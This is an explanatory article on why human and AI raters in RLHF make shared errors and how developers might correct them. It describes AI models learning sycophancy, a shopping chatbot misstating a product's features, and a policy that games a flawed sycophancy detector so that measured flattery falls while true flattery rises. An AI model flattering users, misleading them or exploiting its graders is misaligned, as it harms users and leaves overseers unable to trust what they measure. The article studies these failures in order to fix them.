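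For about 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. This happened slightly more often with prompts that challenged the first answer than with prompts that suggested an answer. The proportion was similar for reward models with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the larger models in this range still had the problem. On most prompts, though, the correcting replies scored higher.

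The next test used best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N replies. The researchers divided the prompts by whether replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average than replies that didn't, then had a different model write new replies. As N grew, the selected reply agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others.

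Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring reply, however small its lead. If a model writes only A and B, each half the time, best-of-N returns A unless all N replies are B. The chance of getting A is therefore 1 − 0.5ᴺ, which is 94% for N = 4 and 99.6% for N = 8. These percentages would be the same if 51% of raters preferred A instead of 60%. In practice, the scores of A-like and B-like replies overlap, so the chance of getting an A-like reply rises more slowly with N.

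These results help interpret the earlier test of Anthropic's reward model, where stronger selection did not clearly increase disempowering replies. An average over all prompts can stay flat while replies to some prompts get worse and replies to others improve. Only a breakdown by prompt would show whether that happened.

Shapira and colleagues also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning and found that it agreed with users' mistakes more often afterward. This fits the theory but is weaker evidence than the best-of-N test, because they did not report the result separately for the two groups of prompts.

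The researchers acknowledge a confounding factor in the measurement. They produced the two sets of replies with different instructions, so the agreeing replies may also sound warmer or less hesitant, and a reward model could be responding to that. They did not control for length or emotional tone. The questions are also an imperfect stand-in for personal advice, and a few are odd, such as one where the user guesses that the chatbot's favourite colour is blue.

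The tests began with finished reward models, so they provide better evidence of how reward affects behaviour than of how raters affect reward. For the effect of raters on reward, the researchers rely on their proof and on earlier findings that raters tend to prefer replies that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness.

### Users who rate answers to their own questions

A rater may prefer a reply that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, or because the rater shares the user's false belief. If the second reason is common, the bias toward agreement should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from independent raters.

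To see why this might be true, suppose that people who hold a misconception choose the agreeing reply 70% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. Users who express the misconception all hold it, so the reward learned from their ratings favours agreement by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If only 20% of independent raters hold it, they choose agreement 38% of the time, and the reward favours correction by 0.49. But if 75% of them hold it, they choose agreement 60% of the time, and the reward favours agreement by 0.405, as in the savings example. Independent raters can correct a belief peculiar to the user, but they offer little protection against one that most people share.

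Thumbs-up ratings and heart emojis come from the people who wrote the prompts, so the conjecture applies directly to this feedback. A fair test would have users and strangers rate the same replies, then train a separate reward model on each group's ratings. Factual questions would give a cleaner result than personal advice, because strangers often lack facts about the user's life.

### A penalty for agreement

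Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward instead of the ratings. When the user's belief is false, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the score of any reply that endorses it:

corrected reward = r − λA

The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = max(0, ln(m₁/m₀) / t)

For the savings pair, the penalty is exactly 0.405 at every t, which cancels the lead A gained from the ratings. Among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, the corrected one is the closest in KL divergence to what ordinary training would have produced, so it preserves as much as possible of whatever else the model learned. The penalty does not make the model honest, since a model that flattered half the time before training will still do so. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so the researchers also derive a single penalty that keeps average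 sycophancy from rising.

They did not test the penalty, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports a similar effect with rewards built from explicit criteria, one of which was sycophancy. The researchers measured how much a model's rating of a text changed when the user claimed to like or dislike it. A larger penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced this change in all three models tested, including for types of text left out of training.

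Some difference remained, partly because the grading of sycophancy was imprecise. If the grader mistakenly gives the more sycophantic reply the lower sycophancy score, even a large penalty favors that reply. Shapira and colleagues have the same concern about their own method, because agreement can be implicit or take the form of selective framing, and a policy trained against a faulty detector may learn to exploit its faults.

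To see how quickly this could happen, suppose that 50% of a model's replies to prompts like the savings one are honest, 40% are flattery that the detector catches, and 10% are flattery that it misses. All the flattery starts with a lead of 0.405, and the developer sets the penalty at the same value.

| Type of reply | Before training | t = 5 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 30% | 7% |
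| Flattery the detector catches | 40% | 24% | 6% |
| Flattery the detector misses | 10% | 46% | 87% |

A developer who measured progress with the detector would see the rate of flattery fall from 40% to 6%, while the true rate rose from 50% to 93%.

The penalty also requires somebody to decide that the user is wrong. This is feasible for the question about muscle and fat, where the answer is known. For reply A, a detector would have to detect a missing warning, and the people who label its training examples could miss the same things the original raters missed.

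### Errors that a reward model can ignore

Many rating errors never reach the policy. A reward model learns from thousands of related comparisons, so it can pick up the general tendency and ignore scattered mistakes. If raters hit the wrong button 30% of the time but otherwise choose the better reply, the data still favour that reply with log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A policy optimised against this reward model can then give the better reply far more than 70% of the time.

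*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) found signs that reward models do not copy every label. The study examined a small public reward model whose training data included 160,800 human comparisons released by Anthropic. On 26% of those pairs, the model scored the reply the human had rejected higher. A version of GPT-4 also judged the pairs. It agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had matched the human both before and after training on this dataset, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had matched neither time.

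The two AI models may have correctly identified bad labels, or they may share an error about what is helpful or harmless. The study had no outside check that could distinguish these explanations. Rewriting replies in a more positive tone often worsened the reward model's mismatch with human choices, so the model was sensitive to style.

A capable model might also have learned enough from its earlier training to see past its raters' mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by replacing the human with a small AI model. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model (the student) on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, which set a ceiling. Their measure of success was

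gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one image test, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%. The student closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model, or about 42%.

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a supervisor at the level of the much older GPT-2. Adding a loss term that favored the model's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. Student reward models trained to predict which ChatGPT replies people prefer, the task closest to RLHF, usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

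### Why regular errors are the hard case

Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of mistake while keeping the supervisor's accuracy the same. When they flipped labels at random, the student became far more accurate than its labels. When the errors came from a simple model that the student could imitate perfectly, the student barely improved on the supervisor. In a third version, they added random errors to the simple model's labels. The student was then about as accurate as the simple model's original labels, so it had filtered out the random errors and learned the simple model's errors.

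The most extreme test put the supervisor's answer in the prompt as an opinion the user expressed before asking for the model's view. The student could then match the labels by agreeing with the user. It recovered an average of 0.002 of the gap, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence term, it recovered 0.046, down from about 0.8.

This problem closely resembles sycophancy. When raters reward agreement with a belief the user has stated, a model can reproduce their mistake from the prompt alone, without learning anything subtle about human psychology.

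The next example compares two invented datasets. In each, 80% of the labels are correct and a fifth of the questions are risky. The errors in the first dataset are random. In the second, raters do well on ordinary questions, but on risky ones they usually prefer a warm reply to a necessary warning.

| | Random errors | Regular errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, ordinary questions | 80% | 90% |
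| Correct labels, risky questions | 80% | 40% |
| Better reply chosen at t = 5, ordinary questions | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Better reply chosen at t = 5, risky questions | 99.9% | 12% |

The figures assume an even split before training and a reward model that can tell risky questions from ordinary ones. A reward model that could not tell them apart would learn only that raters usually prefer the better reply, so it would favor the better reply on risky questions too. Being better at finding patterns therefore helps a reward model deal with random errors, but can make regular errors easier for it to learn.

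Experiments by Burns and colleagues offer some reassurance. Larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, perhaps because a small AI model's mistakes are hard to imitate. Students of all sizes still copied some mistakes, and those much more capable than their supervisors often improved early in training, then got worse as they fitted the supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be much better at imitating people, because their training data is full of human behavior.

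Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make the distinction between errors precise for a simplified class of learners. They divide a supervisor's squared error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it cannot. The student inherits the first part and filters out the second:

student's error = minimum error with correct labels + inherited error

In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. A developer who compared only the supervisors' accuracy would see no difference. As with human raters, the developer needs some correct labels to measure the supervisors' shared error, and so how much error the student will inherit. These results cover linear learners, whose training is far simpler than the full training of a language model.

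Other work since 2023 has also found that success depends on the errors and the data. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its statistical model, a student trained on biased labels does not converge on the truth even with unlimited data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues found that students often did worse than their supervisors when the new examples differed from those the supervisors had learned from. Their remedy learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors, and it tended to give more weight to the more accurate ones. *Trust Functions* (2026) treats working out which labels to trust as the central problem.

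In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents search for better training methods. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents recovered 97% of the gap in five days, while two human researchers had recovered 23% after a week of tuning existing methods. The agents' best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). But when the team adapted one of the agents' leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance. The team suspects the gain was small because they used a crude way of drawing out the model's own judgement.

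The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and use scores based on the correct labels to guide their search. A developer facing an unknown shared error would lack this outside check. The chat labels treated as correct in training and in the main test came from datasets of human preferences, as in the earlier tests with ChatGPT's reward models. A student that matched those labels perfectly would have overcome the mistakes of a small AI model but also learned any mistake that the human raters shared.

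## Ways to improve the judgement before it is aggregated

Developers can also try to prevent shared mistakes before they reach the labels. They can change what raters see, what help they get, what they have to decide and who does the rating. Each change addresses a different cause of error.

| Why the rater errs | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot foresee what will follow from the reply | Hindsight feedback | Simulating the outcome, or waiting for it |
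| Could find the fault but lacks time or skill | AI critiques and fact checks | New errors when the helper is wrong |
| Reads a vague question in their own way | Narrow checks against a written policy | Writing and testing the policy |
| Tires, or cannot keep up with the volume | AI raters | Testing the AI on verified answers |
| Lacks specialist facts | Expert raters | High pay and few qualified people |

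### Showing raters what happened next

A rater who judges reply A has to predict what will happen to the savings, and the reply can influence that prediction. A chatbot can therefore earn a higher rating by making the outcome look better than it will be. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking for the rating after the rater has seen an outcome. It uses simulated outcomes because real ones may be slow or harmful.

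Their main test was an online shop. The customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons in this way:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbots of two shops and decides what to buy from each, if anything.
2. A second model, called the world model, simulates the outcome. In the main version, the customer learns only whether the chosen product has the required feature.
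3. The customer says which shop gave the better service.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on these comparisons in the usual way.

For comparison, they trained other chatbots on immediate feedback, which leaves out the second step. They measured true utility as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the feature. Otherwise,

true utility = price of the cheapest suitable product / price paid

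When trained on immediate feedback, Llama-2-7B, a small and now old model, reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. When it was trained with hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. In one conversation, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although its resolution was not specified. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $1,438 television that had 8K resolution.

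Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, assigning half to each. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy something and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
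|---|---|---|
| Rating before seeing the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have thought the two chatbots were equally good. The results are strong evidence that ratings can improve once people know the outcome, at least when the outcome is simple. But the training feedback came from an AI playing the customer, so the study does not show how well the method works with human labels.

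The simulation can also be wrong, though the chatbot cannot make its forecast more optimistic, because the world model does not see the conversation. Liang and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to mislead. Even when they used the chatbot's own, weaker model as the world model, true utility was 0.12, well above the result with immediate feedback. But in a shop, the simulation only has to establish whether a product has a feature, which is much easier than forecasting whether a friend's venture will succeed. Suppose raters choose A when they see the venture succeed and B when they see it fail. If 20% of such ventures succeed, an accurate simulation gives A 20% of the votes. If the world model wrongly simulates success 80% of the time, A gets 80%, more than the 60% it got without hindsight.

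Even an accurate simulation can mislead raters if each sees only one outcome. If the venture has a 55% chance of gaining the user 5 points and a 45% chance of losing them 10, the average is a loss of 1.75 points. But 55% of raters see it succeed, so A still wins the vote. Showing each rater several outcomes, including bad ones, would help.

The simulation must also run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that comparing two policies on N steps of hindsight, instead of the whole future, introduces an error of at most

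γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the best and worst rewards possible in a step. With γ = 0.9 and a reward range of 1, the limit is 4.8 after six steps, which guarantees very little, but falls to 0.016 after sixty.

Hindsight does not help with harm that the person never notices. In one of the paper's examples, a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight says that only a $950 model has them, although a $770 one does too. The purchase meets the requirement, so the customer has no reason to complain about the extra $180. In the study with people, participants who bought nothing got no new information, so anyone wrongly put off a good product would not have found out. The same problem arises when users pick up a false belief from a conversation and still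 approve of the conversation afterwards. In these cases the rater needs facts that the person lacks, which a simulation of how the person will feel cannot supply.

### Giving raters an AI helper

Raters sometimes miss a fault even when the evidence is in front of them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to point out problems in other models' answers. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into computer code so that the researchers knew what a good review should find. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers, had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each review.

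The team also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again using the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters without critiques lowered the ratings of answers first called flawless by that much only 6% of the time. Part of the gap comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. The paper also reports no independent check of the lowered ratings, so some raters may have believed a false criticism.

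CriticGPT reported imaginary bugs more often than people did. Contractors who worked with it wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model alone. McAleese and colleagues warn that critic models could remove some human biases but add new, consistent ones.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, examined how much of a helper's work raters should see. The task was to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for the majority of raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy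 to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave raters different parts of the fact-checker's output on the difficult sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's own verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right but significantly lowered it where the AI was wrong, with no clear benefit overall. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when raters saw only the evidence.

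If every rater sees the same AI verdict, one AI error can lead many of them to make the same mistake. On the difficult sentences, a loss of about 22.5 points in rater accuracy when the AI is wrong would cancel a gain of 14.7 points when it is right. Unassisted raters were right 61.5% of the time on the sentences the AI got wrong, so a loss of that size would lower their accuracy to 39%. If raters judged independently, a majority of five would then be right on 30% of those sentences instead of 71%.

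The value of help also changes as raters learn. In a later round, more practised raters were 82.7% accurate on the full set without help. Evidence no longer improved their results on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence made their results worse. Jain and colleagues treated the answers of a group of high-quality human raters as correct, so their figures would not reveal a mistake that this group shared with everyone else.

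Raters who are asked to check an AI helper can still miss many of its errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 40% of false negatives, where the AI had missed something, and 51% of false positives. A helper that overlooks a missing warning may therefore be harder to correct than one that raises a false alarm.

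Two AI models that argue against each other might expose each other's mistakes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend opposite statements about little-known scientific and technical developments. They arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The adviser set-up resembles ordinary RLHF, in which a rater sees only the model's case for its reply.

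After the debate, judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Jain and colleagues found no benefit from showing raters two opposing fact checks. But their raters could do their own research online and saw only one round of argument, while Carro and colleagues' raters read three. Neither study tested which difference mattered. For the savings replies, a debate would help only if one side asked what the user would live on.

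### Asking narrower questions

Asking raters "Which reply is better?" leaves them to decide what "better" means. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case at OpenAI in which some annotators ranked replies to messages about self-harm and favoured the ones that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries.

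Their alternative breaks a policy into statements that are either true or false of a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". Rules specify which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable for each kind of request. An AI grader estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the developer adds the results to the ordinary reward:

total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

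Each φ is one of the grader's probabilities, or a combination of several, and each w is a weight. The developer fits the weights to synthetic replies whose correct ranking follows from the rules. People had to label only 518 replies, which the team used to improve the grader's instructions.

The rule-based model scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with willingness to help, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety ratings and 95.8 for one trained only to be helpful. The rule-based model was about as safe as the one trained on human ratings but refused far fewer harmless requests. The method needs an accurate grader, though, and the grader's average accuracy on the hand-labelled statements ranged from 93.6% with the largest model tested to 43.8% with the smallest.

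In the savings case, reply A leads by 0.405 at first. Suppose the developer adds the statement "tells the user they could lose everything", with a weight of 1, and the grader gives a probability of 0.95 that it is true of B and 0.05 that it is true of A. B gains 0.90 on A and leads by about 0.5. But the policy could learn to write a third reply, which praises the plan as warmly as A and adds that any investment can fail. If the grader gives this reply 0.90 on the same statement, it leads B by 0.355. Like the penalty for agreement, a narrow check corrects only the fault that somebody has described, and only as well as the grader can detect it.

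Narrow questions can also help human raters. A rater asked "Does the reply mention what the user would live on?" will look for the answer regardless of the reply's tone. Allowing "I don't know" is also worthwhile, since surveys that offer this option get very different answers from those that don't, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out.

This approach moves the judgement from the rater to whoever writes the policy. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already agreed on a policy, and leave aside how they should do so. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public example of such a policy. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group from several departments approves the final version. The company also considers public feedback.

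In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. By OpenAI's standard, the model should write the plan, and a reply that first insists on an ethical justification is a violation. A rater who prefers that reply because smoking is harmful would be making an error under the policy. Others would say the policy is wrong. OpenAI accepts that such choices depend on values and that a more intelligent model would not settle them.

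Moving the judgement into a published policy lets anyone read the rules and object to them, whereas a bias spread across thousands of private votes is hard to see. But an omission in the policy leads to the same error in every label that relies on it.

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe a way to test the checks themselves. Their collection has 596 prompts covering 225 points in the policy, each with a short rubric. For example, if a user asks for three haiku from a chatbot that must answer only with a single haiku, a reply containing all three fails the rubric. People labelled sample replies as compliant or not, and the team compared these labels with an AI grader's verdicts based on the rubric. When the two differed, reviewers worked out whether the rubric, the grader or the human label was at fault. This is better than assuming the human label is correct,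 but it tests only whether a reply follows the policy, not whether the policy is good.

### Replacing human raters with AI

AI raters address the fatigue, distress and cost of human rating. A model can compare replies about self-harm all day without strain, and can read in full a 5,000-token passage that a human rater has only three minutes to judge. It can apply the same instructions to millions of replies. Whether it avoids human mistakes depends on its training data and the information it is given.

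The shopping experiments show that an AI can reproduce a human error. Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer, an AI, with real people in ten scenarios, each judged by 30 participants. The AI preferred the same shop as the human majority in all ten. Ten scenarios are too few to establish perfect agreement, because an AI that matched the majority 75% of the time would still match it in all ten about 6% of the time. Like a human customer, the AI had heard only the chatbot's account of the products and believed it, and the chatbot trained entirely on its immediate feedback brought customers a utility of −0.71. The AI became a useful judge when the researchers showed it the outcome.

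Developers can also build human mistakes into an AI rater by the way they choose it. Suppose they test two candidates against people's votes on pairs like the savings one. A candidate that always picks the better reply, B, agrees with 40% of the votes, while one that always picks A agrees with 60%, so the developers would reject the better rater. To avoid this, they have to test candidates against verified answers.

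AI raters also make their own errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes machine labels as potentially brittle or exploitable, meaning that the model being trained may find replies that fool the judge. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could have been due to chance. Larger panels of AI judges did not do significantly better. A remedy that works for people therefore needs separate testing with AI raters before a developer relies on it for them.

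### Where expertise helps

Experts are most useful when a mistake comes from a missing fact. A pharmacist may recognise a dangerous dose that an ordinary rater would approve, and someone who works with start-ups knows how often they fail. The start-up expert would see the risk in the savings replies, but has no special authority over whether loyalty to a friend is worth the risk.

Raters need expertise that matches the task. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues knew Python, but sometimes didn't know the software library involved. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on AI-written statements of the conditions a program's output should satisfy. The programmers could tell thorough statements from weaker ones to some extent, but struggled to find logical errors. Ten other developers thought aloud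 as they worked, and often compared each part of a statement with the documentation. This method can miss an error when a statement resembles the documentation but means something different.

Experts may also lack facts about the user, because they see only text and not the history and manner a doctor would draw on. Jafari and colleagues cite an analysis of past studies that found clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. The psychiatrists in their own study disagreed largely because they had different ideas of good care, which further medical training would not necessarily change. Experts can state the relevant facts and explain where they differ, but somebody else has to decide which approach the model should follow.

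Experts are expensive, so developers can reserve them for replies on subjects that ordinary raters are likely to know too little about, such as medicines or law, even when those raters agree.

### A worked audit

A developer can find out which remedy a group of raters needs by hiding test items among their ordinary work. The budget might allow for 100 repeated items, 100 reworded items and 200 items with verified answers.

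Each rater sees some pairs of replies again after a week or more, with the order swapped. Frequent changes of preference suggest that raters are careless, have no settled view or favour whichever reply comes first. Some instability is normal. In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found that 20% of very similar items scored by the same person had scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

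Rewording a reply shows whether its style sways raters' votes in one direction. For example, the developer might make reply B warmer while keeping all its warnings. If B's share of the votes rises from 40% to 55%, raters are responding to tone. With 100 independent votes on each version, the 95% confidence interval for this change is about ±14 points, so detecting a smaller change would require more votes. Neither test shows how raters understand the question, so the developer should also ask some of them to explain their choices.

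Measuring accuracy requires the 200 items with verified answers. Some can contain factual claims that the developer has checked against records, and others can contain planted faults, like the bugs in the CriticGPT study. To test whether raters notice missing warnings, the developer can delete a warning the user needs from a sound reply and ask which version is better. Unlike golden questions, the items should be hard enough to reveal a blind spot. Planted faults may still differ from natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs were harder to catch than bugs that raters had already reported.

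The developer then scores whatever label training would use. If that is the majority of five raters, the audit should score the majority. For n independent items with a share p correct, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.6 and n = 200, the interval is 60% ± 6.8 points, or about 53% to 67%. It is wider when the errors are correlated. If 20 raters judge ten items each, and errors by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1.9 times as large (1 + 9 × 0.1) and the interval becomes ±9.4 points. Recording when each rater saw each item would also let the developer run the test for strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose.

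An overall score of 60% suggests that raters are right more often than not. The invented breakdown below gives a different picture.

| Type of harm | Items | Correct labels | Share correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 60 | 48 | 80% | 70–90% |
| Dangerous instructions | 50 | 40 | 80% | 69–91% |
| Flattery of a bad decision | 40 | 17 | 43% | 27–58% |
| Missing warning | 50 | 15 | 30% | 17–43% |
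| All items | 200 | 120 | 60% | 53–67% |

For missing warnings, the whole interval lies below 50%, so most labels of this kind are probably wrong and extra votes would make them worse. For flattery, the interval includes 50%, and the developer would need about 170 items to tell a true rate of 43% from 50%. The overall score also depends on the mix of items. If missing warnings and flattery each made up 5% of the real training data, and the other two types made up the rest equally, overall accuracy would be about 76%, even though the raters would be just as likely to overlook a missing warning.

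The developer could ask raters to check for the main risks instead of asking them the general question, or show them what might happen to the user. It could then test the raters on 50 new items with missing warnings. If the share they judged correctly rose from 30% to 60%, the improvement would be 30 points, with an interval of about ±19 points.
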